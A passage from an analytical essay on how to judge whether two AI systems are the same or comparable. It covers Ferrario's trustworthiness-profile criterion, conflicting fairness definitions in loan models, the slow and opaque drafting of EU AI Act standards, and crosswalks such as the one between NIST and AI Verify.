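Each of these kinds contains the next (φ₁ ⊃ φ₂ ⊃ φ₃). A decision tree and a neural network can both belong to φ₂, but only the network can belong to φ₃. The choice of description therefore rules out some comparisons before anyone measures anything. Ferrario lets whoever makes the comparison pick any level, and treats every verdict as relative to the kind they picked.

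The engineering half of function+ fits AI less well. No single operational principle is shared by all medical AI systems or all spam filters, because what counts as working correctly depends on the norms of the society or organisation that builds and uses them. Most AI systems also have no normal configuration. Some of their components follow patents or industry standards, but a whole system, such as a sepsis predictor, usually does not.

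Ferrario fills the gap by replacing the operational principle with a system's trustworthiness profile, which is its set of contracts. Any design that meets the contracts counts as normal. For example, an engineer could meet a cap on false positives by changing the training data or by adjusting the model's outputs afterwards, and the profile does not distinguish between the two.

The last piece is the trustworthiness level, for which Ferrario uses the symbol τ. The criterion itself is short. Two systems *x* and *y* are the same at time *t* if and only if:

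1. they belong to the same kind φ,
2. they have equal trustworthiness profiles, and
3. τₓ(*t*) = τᵧ(*t*), so their trustworthiness levels are equal at that time.

Two systems are "the same" here if they are the same when considered as systems of that kind, even if they are separate programs on separate servers. The formal definition also assumes that both systems entered service at the same moment. This is rarely true of real products, but the three conditions would work without that assumption.

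Ferrario illustrates the criterion with two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse. They run different deep learning models and differ somewhat in accuracy, reliability and safety, but they have the same profile and equal overall levels, so under the criterion they are identical as sorting robots. One costs more to run, and the warehouse managers find this result hard to accept. Their objection is reasonable, because they care about cost and no contract in the profile covers it.

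Copies of one program can also become different systems. In another example, a company sells the same tool for finding small bone fractures in X-rays to two hospitals. On the first day the copies have equal profiles and levels. One hospital then retrains its copy often, on carefully chosen and varied data, while the other retrains rarely, on smaller datasets and with little checking. After a while the first copy is more accurate and more robust, and the two are no longer the same system. A judgment that two systems are the same therefore applies only to a particular time. The same criterion applies to one system at two times. If the neglected copy's level has dropped since its first day, it is no longer the same system the hospital bought.

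### Two assumptions and a limit

As Ferrario states, the criterion assumes that the contracts in both profiles have a common level of formulation and that the two level functions have the same formulation.

Without the first assumption, the second condition of the criterion is hard to apply. Of the two hospitals in the first section, one has a contract about overall accuracy and the other has a contract about errors in each age group. The hospitals may disagree about what they want, or they may want much the same thing and have written it down in different levels of detail. Comparing the contracts isn't enough to tell which.

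The second assumption matters because a level is only a number. Suppose one hospital awards level 1 for accuracy of at least 90%, while another requires at least 95% for level 1 and awards level 0.5 for anything between 70% and 95%. Two copies of a program with 92% accuracy, one at each hospital, would have levels of 1 and 0.5, so they would count as different under the criterion. A system with 92% accuracy at the first hospital and one with 97% at the second would both have level 1. When a profile holds several contracts, their weights can have a similar effect.

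Ferrario concludes that the criterion applies to AI systems from social systems that "share comparable standards for trustworthiness requirements", and considers the assumptions reasonable where standardised procedures exist or where policy could enforce them. The need for comparable standards excludes comparisons between a system built to China's numerical pass rates and one built to the "appropriate level" of accuracy in the EU's AI Act. It also excludes many comparisons within the EU, because the Act lets each provider choose its own metrics and thresholds.

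### Two fair lenders

A loan example shows what happens as a contract becomes more exact. Two lenders use AI systems to flag applicants who are likely to default, and they refuse everyone flagged. The applicants come from two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would default.

Systems *x* and *y* both flag 80% of the defaulters in each group. System *x* also wrongly flags 20% of the people in each group who would have repaid, while system *y* wrongly flags 20% of them in group A and 5% in group B.

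| | *x*, group A | *x*, group B | *y*, group A | *y*, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Good borrowers wrongly flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Flags that are right | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Both lenders have promised to be fair. The lender with system *x* means that error rates must be equal in the two groups, so a good borrower is equally likely to be refused in either, which researchers call equalised odds. The lender with system *y* means that refusals must be correct equally often in both groups, which is called predictive parity. Each system meets its own lender's contract but not the other's. With system *x*, half the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, compared with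 a fifth in group A. With system *y*, a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless it made the flags perfect. Let *p* be the share of a group who would default, *c* the share of defaulters that the system catches, and *r* the share of its flags that are right. Correct flags make up *pc* of the group. Wrong flags must then make up *pc*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and they all fall on the good borrowers, who are 1 − *p* of the group. The share of good borrowers wrongly flagged is therefore

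*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* × *c*

If *c* and *r* are both 0.8, this gives 0.20 when half the group would default and 0.05 when a fifth would. So if two groups default at different rates, and the system catches the same share of defaulters in both and its flags are right equally often, it must wrongly flag different shares of good borrowers. The only exceptions are when every flag is right or the system catches no defaulters.

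Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this incompatibility and showed it in COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity for cutoffs of 4 or higher on its scale, but its error rates differed between groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) adds that a system can combine predictive parity with equal catch rates if its owner accepts unequal false positive rates, as in system *y*.

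If both profiles contained only the words "treat applicants fairly", the profiles would be equal. If the levels were also equal, *x* and *y* would count as the same system under Ferrario's criterion, even though *x* refuses 120 more good borrowers in group B. If the profiles instead contained the two exact contracts, *x* and *y* would count as different systems, although the software would be unchanged.

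### Why "close enough" fails

Exact contracts come with exact measurements, and two measurements almost never agree to the last decimal place. If we allow some tolerance and call two systems the same when their levels differ by no more than 0.05, two systems can each match a third without matching each other. For example, a system at 0.84 matches both a system at 0.80 and one at 0.88, but those two differ by 0.08 and do not match.

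Identity cannot behave like this because it is transitive, which means that if one thing is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, then the first is the same as the third. Matching without transitivity would also cause trouble in practice. A provider could update a product ten times, lower its level by 0.04 each time, and truthfully report after every update that the product was still within tolerance of the previous version, even though its level had fallen from 0.90 to 0.50 overall. Ferrario therefore rejects distance-based matching and requires levels to be exactly equal.

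Carrara and Gaio point out in *Towards a Formal Account of Identity Criteria* that the problem affects any measured quantity, because many small differences add up to a large one. They review several ways to replace a faulty matching rule with the nearest transitive one. The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested either merging everything that a chain of matches connects, which would make all three systems count as the same, or removing matches until no conflict remains. Removing matches leaves a choice between pairing 0.80 with 0.84 and pairing 0.84 with 0.88, and the numbers give no reason to prefer either pair. Rafael De Clercq and Leon Horsten proposed choosing whichever grouping changes the fewest of the original matches. For these three systems that produces a tie, because merging all of them adds one match and either pairing removes one.

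A fourth system with a level of 0.82 would break the tie. It matches 0.80 and 0.84 but not 0.88, so putting 0.88 in a group of its own changes one match, while every other grouping changes at least two. Whether the systems at 0.84 and 0.88 count as the same would therefore depend on whether another company had released a product with a level of 0.82. An authority could hardly justify ending a company's certificate because a competitor had launched a product. This dependence may be acceptable in philosophy. Carrara and Soavi (2014) argue in *Artifact Kinds, Identity Criteria, and Logical Adequacy* that a lack of transitivity alone does not show that artifacts lack proper identity, because approximation can repair the logic.

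Bands are the better fix, and Ferrario's toy function from the first section already has them. Every system with an accuracy of at least 90% gets level 1, so any two systems in that band match and transitivity holds. But systems at 89.9% and 90.1% fall in different bands and count as different, while systems at 90.1% and 99.9% count as the same. In the 2026 paper on the AI Act, Ferrario extends the idea to accuracy and safety together, with three plateaus of high, medium and low trustworthiness. Small fluctuations within a plateau don't change a system's level, and a fall from one plateau to the next is a reason to consider reassessing the system. Whoever defines the bands chooses where their edges fall, which is another reason why both systems need the same level function.

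### Buyers usually want a ranking

The hospital in the first section that was choosing between two triage systems asked which was better, not whether they were the same. A buyer who already owns a system often needs only an assurance that the replacement is at least as good.

System *y* is at least as good as system *x* on every figure in the loan table. It catches as many defaulters in each group, wrongly flags no more good borrowers in group A and 120 fewer in group B, and its flags are right at least as often. A lender can rank the two systems without deciding whether they are the same or what fairness means. Someone who values equality between the groups for its own sake may still prefer *x*, but would have to defend refusing 120 more people in group B who would have repaid, with no benefit to anyone in group A.

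Ranking also avoids the trouble with tolerances. If one system's level is at least as high as a second's, and the second's is at least as high as a third's, then the first is at least as high as the third. (This holds for "at least as high" but not for "at most 0.05 lower", so the tolerance cannot come back in through the side door.)

Its weakness is that it often gives no answer. If *y* caught only 70% of the defaulters in group B, neither system would be at least as good as the other on every measure. The lender would then have to decide how many missed defaulters it would accept to avoid refusing one good borrower. Ranking also requires comparable figures. If one lender publishes only the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags, and the other publishes only the share of its flags that are right, a buyer who sees 20% and 80% can't tell which system is better. The formula above converts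 one figure into the other, but the buyer would also need to know the default rate and the share of defaulters caught.

Ferrario suggests that a theory of identity also helps decide whether one system is better than another. It does when the two systems share a profile, since a level of 1 ranks above a level of 0.5, although systems in the same band still tie. When the profiles differ, the 2025 criterion does not rank them. According to Case's *Operational Identity* (2026), Ferrario's later work, which uses a branch of mathematics called category theory, contains both weaker and stronger relations than identity. One is a directed relation that holds from one state of a system to another if the system can get there while preserving its trustworthiness. That is closer to "at least as good", but it concerns how a system may change, while a buyer is choosing between two products.

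### Making an exact contract vaguer

When one specification is more detailed than another, the obvious way to compare them is to ignore the extra detail. This works in some cases, and Case's paper helps explain which. Case, a computer scientist, studies the rules record systems use to determine whether two records refer to the same thing. Any such rule sorts the records into groups. One rule is finer than another if it never groups two records that the other separates.

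The same idea applies to rules for comparing AI systems. Suppose testers run two triage systems on the same patients. If the systems have equal false positive rates in every age group, they must also have equal rates for all patients pooled. The rule that requires equal rates in each age group is therefore finer than the rule that requires equal pooled rates. Similarly, if a system wrongly gives high priority to at most 7.5% of non-urgent patients in each age group, its overall rate cannot exceed 7.5%, because the pooled rate is a weighted average of the group rates. A buyer whose tender caps only the pooled rate can therefore accept evidence that a supplier produced for a contract with the same cap on every age group.

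A buyer who compares systems by their pooled rates misses some of the differences between them. The first section described a system that wrongly promotes 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones, for a pooled rate of 6.5%. Under the pooled cap, it is equivalent to a system that wrongly promotes 6.5% of both groups. The hospital wrote the per-group contract to tell these two systems apart. Per-group results can also be used to check a pooled cap, but a pooled rate of 6.5% doesn't show how the errors are divided between young and old patients.

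Vagueness helps even less when neither rule is finer than the other. Case gives an example from the drafting of rules. One revision can change a rule's structure but keep its content, and another can do the reverse. Someone who identifies rules by content will say that only the first revision preserves the rule, while someone who identifies them by structure will say that only the second does. The two loan contracts conflict similarly, because *x* satisfies one and breaks the other, and *y* does the opposite. Removing detail from "equal error rates" never produces "flags that are right equally often". The lenders can agree only on wording as vague as "be fair", which doesn't exclude much.

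The lenders would do better to specify more detail. Four counts for each group are enough to check both contracts: the number of defaulters, the number of good borrowers, and how many of each the system flagged. If each lender published those eight numbers, either could test the other's system against its own definition of fairness. They would still need to agree on who counts as a defaulter and which groups to report, but these are smaller questions than what fairness is.

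### Detail has no natural end

More detail narrows the range of designs that satisfy a contract, but Ferrario argues in a footnote that no feasible amount would leave a single possible design for every contract, so adding detail won't always make comparison trivial. To leave only one design, a contract would have to specify the data and how its statistics may shift, every step of preparing the data, the features the model uses and the choice of model. Such a contract would be impractical to manage and too rigid to let the system adapt when conditions change.

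A contract that leaves the design open lets a buyer compare a decision tree with a neural network by what they do, but it also allows differences that the contract doesn't mention. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes one. Researchers trained loan models to satisfy one of three fairness criteria (equal approval rates, equalised odds or predictive parity) and trained another model for accuracy alone. The fairness criteria considerably improved parity between men and women with little loss of performance. But women the models rejected still needed more effort than men to get the decision overturned, even though the two groups had statistically similar default rates and credit scores.

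Two lenders could therefore agree on a fairness contract, both keep it, and still differ in how hard a refused woman has to work to qualify next time. They could add a contract about effort, but someone would presumably find another gap. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair. The theorem concerns exact fairness, and the same paper shows that approximate fairness is possible with some loss of predictive power, so it is no reason to abandon checklists. But a fairness profile will always leave out some part of fairness, and Ferrario's criterion can compare systems only on what the profile includes.

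Each added contract also makes it less likely that two independent teams will produce equal profiles. A profile with one vague line will match many others but give the buyer little information. The buyer would learn a great deal from a profile with forty exact lines, but it would probably match only profiles copied from it or from a common template.

### A decision procedure for the AI Act

The 2026 paper turns the criterion into a procedure that auditors could follow. The AI Act already has a rule for deciding whether a system remains the same over time. If a provider makes a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose, the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. But the Act has no rule for deciding whether two systems on the market at the same time are the same. Other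 EU rules, such as those on "equivalence" between medical devices, help for some products, but Ferrario finds no criterion for systems that are high-risk because of their use and are not part of a regulated product.

The proposed procedure asks three questions in order, and a "no" to any of them ends the comparison.

| Question | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|
| Do the systems have the same intended purpose? | Context and conditions of use, target population, uses the provider excludes |
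| Do they have the same trustworthiness profile? | Metrics, test methods and datasets, thresholds, the rule for combining results |
| Do they have the same trustworthiness level now? | Current measurements, signs of decline, relevant incidents |

Ferrario explains the need for it with a case about border control. National authorities want to buy two face-recognition systems from one vendor for two airports. Both systems use the same open-source models to find and classify faces, and both passed the same tests of accuracy, robustness, safety and reliability. They differ in their interfaces and some workflow details. One is also faster, and the vendor wants a much higher monthly fee for it. The authorities reply that the systems are the same, because passengers are queuing anyway and a slightly quicker match makes no difference to them. They propose to buy the slower system, or the faster one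 at the ordinary price. The vendor objects that the faster system scores higher on an index of "system operational adequacy", which combines speed with other measures of efficiency.

Both systems have the same purpose, so who is right depends on whether speed is part of the profile. If neither profile mentions it, the profiles match, the tests show equal levels, and the authorities are right. If only the faster system's profile has a contract about speed, the comparison ends at the second question and the vendor is right. If both profiles have one, the answer depends on the level function. Suppose the contract requires a match within two seconds, and the systems take 0.4 and 1.1 seconds. They get equal levels if the function has a single band for everything under two seconds, but different levels if it has an extra band below half a second.

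The vendor writes the technical documentation that contains the metrics, so it has a good deal of influence over whether its two products count as the same. Without lying, it can affect the result by choosing what to put in the profile. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify these choices in a standard format, which would at least let the authorities see them. The faster system is at least as good as the slower one on everything the authorities measured, but that verdict would not determine whether the extra speed is worth the fee, which depends on the queues at a particular airport.

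The verdict matters more for evidence. If two systems are judged the same, the auditor records which tests, documents and corrective actions can carry over, how long the verdict remains valid and what would trigger a new check. If they are not, the evidence for one does not count for the other, and the second system needs its own assessment, further documents or separate monitoring. Producing this evidence accounts for much of the cost of compliance, so suppliers with many similar products would have good reason to want them judged the same.

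Ferrario presents the procedure as a conceptual aid and has not tested it on real audits. The 2025 criterion assumes that both profiles have the same level of detail and yields no result when they don't. The 2026 procedure lacks this restriction. Suppose two resellers market the same triage program under different names. One reseller's file has a single contract, "accuracy of at least 90%". The other's adds a cap on false positives in each age group and a description of the test data. An auditor who follows the three questions literally will find that the profiles differ and record two copies of one program as "not the same". Ferrario warns that without standard reporting, authorities may struggle to tell whether functionally identical systems are really distinct.

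That mistake is fairly harmless in testing, where the second reseller has to repeat some work but patients are no less safe. After an accident, the same mistake could be dangerous. If one hospital discovers that its copy gives low priority to older patients with sepsis, the other hospital's copy very likely does too. But a file marked "not the same" suggests that the warning does not apply there. A supplier that wanted to limit the damage from a defect would even have a motive to describe each version of its product differently.

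It would help to allow a third verdict, "indeterminate", besides pass and fail. Case's audit of record systems returns this verdict when its inputs are too unreliable to support a comparison. An auditor who finds two profiles written in different amounts of detail has much the same problem. With a verdict of "indeterminate", the second reseller would still have to produce its own test results, and the authorities could still send the sepsis warning to both hospitals.

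## The case for one common specification

Two resellers of the same triage program can document it so differently that no auditor can match their files. The obvious remedy is for everyone to use one specification, with the same measures, tests and reporting format. The EU is attempting something close to this for high-risk AI through technical standards, and its experience is the best available evidence on whether the remedy works.

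### What a shared format would fix

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, start from the problem assessors face. The AI Act prescribes outcomes and processes rather than designs, so without standards every provider has to devise its own proof that its system is good enough, and every assessor has to judge evidence that differs from file to file. Suppose an assessor receives files on three triage systems. The first reports accuracy on last year's patients. The second reports calibration, which is how well the system's stated probabilities match what happens, on a public dataset. The third contains an argument by the supplier's engineers that the design is safe. Each file might be convincing, but the assessor cannot tell whether all three systems met the same requirements.

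Bisconti and Galisai want every claim in a file to point to a test report or process record that follows an agreed template. Safety figures would come with confidence intervals, so a supplier whose system wrongly promoted 15 of 200 non-urgent older patients would report a rate of 7.5% with an interval of roughly 4% to 12%. Suppliers would also provide a software environment in which outsiders could rerun the tests. These requirements would let people compare systems and notice when an update has made one worse, though Bisconti and Galisai admit that they don't make a system safer by themselves.

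A provider that substantially modifies its system has to pay for a new assessment, but the Act leaves unclear how much detail the original description needs. Ferrario argues that competing firms may exploit this ambiguity. For example, if two suppliers retrain their triage models and accuracy falls from 93% to 90% in both cases, the supplier that declared "at least 92%" probably has to go back to its assessor, while the one that declared "high accuracy" can call the change routine. The first supplier will be tempted to write something vaguer next time. A template that requires a number from both suppliers removes that temptation.

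The template would cover a system's purpose as well as its performance. Ferrario wants providers to document the technical task, what users do with the system, the social role it comes to play and the uses the provider excludes. The technical task isn't enough on its own, because "generates text from prompts" accurately describes a chatbot but omits that people use it as a therapist. The performance section would be modelled on the structured follow-up forms in EU medical device law and the American government's catalogue of cybersecurity controls. Providers would combine their results into one composite level, much as a car's star rating combines many safety checks. Ferrario prefers a composite because an authority that monitored each contract separately would be alerted to every small drop in performance.

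Ferrario does not expect everyone to use the same weights, since priorities differ between settings, and this limits the composite's usefulness. Suppose system A scores 95 for accuracy and 80 for fairness between age groups, and system B scores 88 for both. A hospital that gives accuracy 70% of the weight gets 90.5 for A and 88 for B. A hospital that weights the two equally gets 87.5 for A and 88 for B, so the ranking reverses. A buyer who sees only composites can't tell whether a gap comes from the systems or from the weights. A buyer who has the four underlying scores, measured in the same way, can apply its own weights. The shared measures are therefore the main basis for comparing products, and the composite is mainly useful for tracking one product over time.

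Under the AI Act, some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is seeking comments on a draft template for this assessment. Those organisations will have to use the final version, so the EU can evidently impose a common form without a standards committee. But the form standardises only the questions, and two hospitals can answer the same question with different measures.

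### How a European standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have confined much of their product law to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, which private organisations write. For AI, the relevant organisations are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write the AI standards.

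| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | Names the legal provisions that need standards and sets deadlines |
| Drafting | Experts whom the national bodies appoint to JTC 21 | Write the text, while Commission officials observe and advise without a vote |
| Public enquiry | Anyone interested, through the national bodies | Comment on the finished draft |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Adopt or reject the standard |
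| Assessment | European Commission | Checks the standard against the law and the request |
| Citation | European Commission | Publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal |

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An annex maps the standard's requirements to the provisions of the law. Bisconti and Galisai want this mapping to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague mapping weakens the legal protection and makes lawsuits more likely.

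A standard gives this protection once it is cited in the Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. A provider may take another route, but then has to defend its own method in detail. Few firms will want to, and *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) describes such standards as often mandatory in practice. The arrangement appeals to anyone who hopes to compare systems because it gives competitors a strong reason to use the same methods without legally requiring them to.

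### One standard so far

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The EU gave the delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

The first citation came on 14 October 2026, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026). It was for EN 18286:2026, the standard on quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The other standards for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, bias and conformity assessment, were still in development that month. So was the "trustworthiness framework", which Gornet calls the main standard for complying with the Act. The Commission had not yet requested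 any standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. A management-system standard like this governs how a company makes decisions. It can require a triage supplier to set its thresholds before testing, put a named person in charge of them and keep the results, but the supplier still chooses the thresholds.

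The two suppliers in the hospital example could therefore both follow EN 18286 and keep their different contracts. The presumption would cover only their quality management, so each would still have to show that its level of accuracy was "appropriate". The buyer would learn that the suppliers' figures probably came from an orderly process and that somebody would notice if they got worse, but not which system misses fewer urgent patients.

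Quality management was probably the easiest place to start, because other industries have practised it for decades. The standards on measured behaviour are harder. When the European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems. Its checklist calls for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices and for reproducible tests.

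Both criteria are hard for AI systems to meet. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, even under nominally identical settings. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that testers should aim to reproduce the measured property rather than identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the random seeds and software versions for a baseline run, then vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use and check that the error rate stays within a declared range. That seems the right target for triage, because a hospital can tolerate slightly different probabilities from day to day if the share of urgent patients missed stays the same.

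Thresholds are a deeper problem, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai conclude that no general AI standard can set meaningful thresholds for every sector. They propose a general standard that defines families of tests, with a "profile" for each use that sets the thresholds. In one of their examples, triage, the profile would set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent patients the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent patients it correctly gives low priority), and would require calibration across demographic groups.

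Such a profile would answer most of the third hospital's question from the first section. Both suppliers would have to report both rates, and the system that gives every patient low priority would fail because its sensitivity is zero, even though its specificity is perfect. But the general text would then need separate profiles for triage, hiring, credit and other uses, each with its own arguments about numbers, so there would no longer be one specification. Gornet also recommends that standards focus on particular uses, having found that the EU's general approach hinders precise requirements.

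### Who decides what is fair

Profiles would make the drafters' choices matter more, and critics already think those choices are too big for a standards committee. JTC 21's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano explains that it will help determine how companies test for bias and what counts as fair under Article 10 of the Act. Public bodies usually settle such questions. In February 2025, for example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm discriminated in delivering job advertisements, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion in October 2025.

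Gornet argues that even technical-looking definitions in a standard contain value judgments, and that the private bodies that write standards over-represent large multinational companies. In her interviews with JTC 21 experts, she found that those from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to take part.

In response, the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that far more rights experts take part in this standards work than in other work on product safety. It named the consumer organisation ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC and the equality network Equinet, among others. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey of JTC 21's working groups.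 It also argued that industry has to take part because it has the technical knowledge and will use the standards. If a cited standard still falls short of the law, any member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The survey counts participants, so it does not address Gornet's point that a company team can do more than a single unpaid academic can. The EU funds some participation. Its grants to ETUC average €366,000 a year, but they cover all of ETUC's standards work, not only AI.

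Formal objections are a limited safeguard because they test only whether a standard satisfies the law. Article 10 is broad enough that several incompatible definitions of fairness might satisfy it. If the committee chose equal error rates over equal precision, Parliament could dislike the choice and still have no grounds to object. Objections work best against plainly deficient standards, while the charge about democratic mandate mostly concerns standards that are defensible but open to dispute.

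A better reply is that until the bias standard is in force, each provider picks its own definition of fairness, and no provider has a democratic mandate either. A committee at least produces a single text that journalists and equality bodies can read and criticize. The presumption of conformity also does not displace other law, so a company that followed the bias standard could presumably still lose a discrimination case like the one Facebook lost.

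### Drafting behind closed doors

That reply depends on people being able to see what the committee does, and at present they see little of it. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations involved. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal who else took part or whom they represented. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), one of the main public sources on JTC 21's work, carries a notice that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers with detailed questions to their national standards body.

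Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. It relied partly on a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards at issue.

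The European Commission answered that the judgment does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited. It also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. The Commission said it does not know who the experts work for. The platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents shows only which national body appointed each expert.

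The Commission declined to apply the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone from a company that makes AI systems. This is a fair argument against the conflict rule, but it doesn't justify withholding a list of participants and their employers.

In a letter of April 2026, which appears in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. On 25 November she found no maladministration by the European Commission, but two days later she asked it to make the drafting process more transparent, as announced in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development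 of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The European Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Legislators could use it to require standards bodies to publish minutes and affiliations, which would cost them far less than giving away the texts they sell.

### Slower than the technology

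Forty-one months passed between the Commission's request and the first citation, and AI developers released several generations of models in that time. Governments can move faster when they write the rules themselves. China's national standard for generative AI, which includes pass rates, took effect less than two years after the technical document it replaced.

The AI Act similarly lets the European Commission issue its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It values standards because they reflect a consensus of industry and society, which a text it wrote alone would lack.

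Defenders of standards answer that a good standard need not change with each new model. Bisconti and Galisai would standardise the parts that change slowly, such as how to document data, which types of test to run and which changes call for a new assessment. Accompanying libraries of simulated attacks and failures would get regular updates. Where nobody knows the right threshold, a provider would release its system in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

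A standard that names a dataset and a pass mark lets a buyer compare two systems directly, but it goes out of date quickly, especially once the dataset's questions leak into training data. A standard that only requires suppliers to test robustness with suitable methods could last for twenty years, but two suppliers could follow it and report results that can't be compared.

### Why agreement stops at principles

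Committees also have their own reason to stay general, which is to avoid hard choices. Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters and found that some principles had spread throughout the field, while others remained specific to certain kinds of organisation. A company can easily endorse a popular principle such as fairness, because it does not have to give up its preferred measure of it. A technical standard should settle such choices, but Gornet found that the standards bodies avoid them by keeping their texts at a high level, and so repeat the charters they were supposed to make precise. She warns that the trustworthiness framework may largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

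If she is right, Europe could have a complete set of common standards and still be unable to compare two triage systems. In its 2025 review, the Commission pressed the drafters for better technical requirements, so the final texts may be more exact than the drafts she studied. The standard on bias will be a good test of this, since it can hardly be useful without favouring some measures of fairness over others.

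Agreement between continents is harder still. The Vienna Agreement lets CEN and the International Organization for Standardization work on standards in parallel, and Bisconti and Galisai urge European drafters to reuse clauses from international standards where they can. But the drafters could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, because the European Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because of its concept of risk.

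The EU is trying again for a worldwide pact on AI, through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels, which had failed to win over President Trump, hopes the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections will make a deal more likely. Governments could probably agree that developers should test powerful models before release. But a pact that specified the tests would also have to settle which harms count and how much of each is tolerable, and the EU is still settling those questions for itself.

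## The case for translating between specifications

Governments that can't agree on one specification could each keep their own, including their preferred definitions of fairness, and work out how far meeting one specification shows that a system meets the others. A supplier that had met Singapore's framework would then know which American or European requirements it had already met and which still needed work.

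In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) call this goal regulatory interoperability, which they define as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. They hope it will ease trade, lower barriers for new firms and stop multinationals from shopping around for the most lenient regulator. Firms have many rules and standards to translate between, since the paper cites datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects.

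### Crosswalks

The simplest translation is a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen for the American AI Risk Management Framework. They link it to several ISO standards, a Korean guidebook, Japan's guidelines for business, and AI Verify, a Singaporean framework that companies use to check their own systems against 11 principles.

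When the first version of Singapore's crosswalk appeared in October 2023, IMDA, the government agency responsible for AI Verify, announced that the two frameworks "are aligned". The AI Verify Foundation said that companies could achieve the desired outcomes of both by using AI Verify. NIST is more guarded. It warns that including a crosswalk in its list does not imply endorsement or mean that either text comprehensively covers the other.

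The table in NIST (2023) supports the guarded reading. It matches whole categories, and it lists about 30 AI Verify items, from 11 headings, beside the category on evaluating systems for trustworthy characteristics. A company that had completed one of those items could not tell from the table how much of the category it had covered.

A much finer-grained table from NIST (2025) matches individual actions in NIST's guidance on generative AI to individual AI Verify processes, but it contains only item numbers. One row pairs "MS-2.11-002" with "Fairness 7.2.1". To find out what these two items have in common, a reader has to open both NIST's Generative AI Profile and IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

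| | NIST action MS-2.11-002 | AI Verify process 7.2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Systemic bias across demographic groups | Possible harms to individuals or groups |
| Measure | Performance for each group, formal fairness metrics where appropriate, field tests, red-teaming | Benchmarks and red-teaming that try to draw out harms such as toxic output |
| Threshold | None | Whatever the company's own stakeholders find acceptable |
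| Evidence | Documented results, in no set form | Documented results from a testing tool |

The topics match fairly well, and both items include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs, but the measures match poorly. Suppose a hospital's triage assistant, which runs on a language model, is never rude but gives high priority to 95 of every 100 urgent younger patients and only 80 of every 100 urgent older ones. Its supplier could run a benchmark for toxic output, have a product manager accept the score, file the results and tick "yes" for process 7.2.1. An American buyer who relied on the crosswalk would wrongly assume that somebody had checked for differences between groups.

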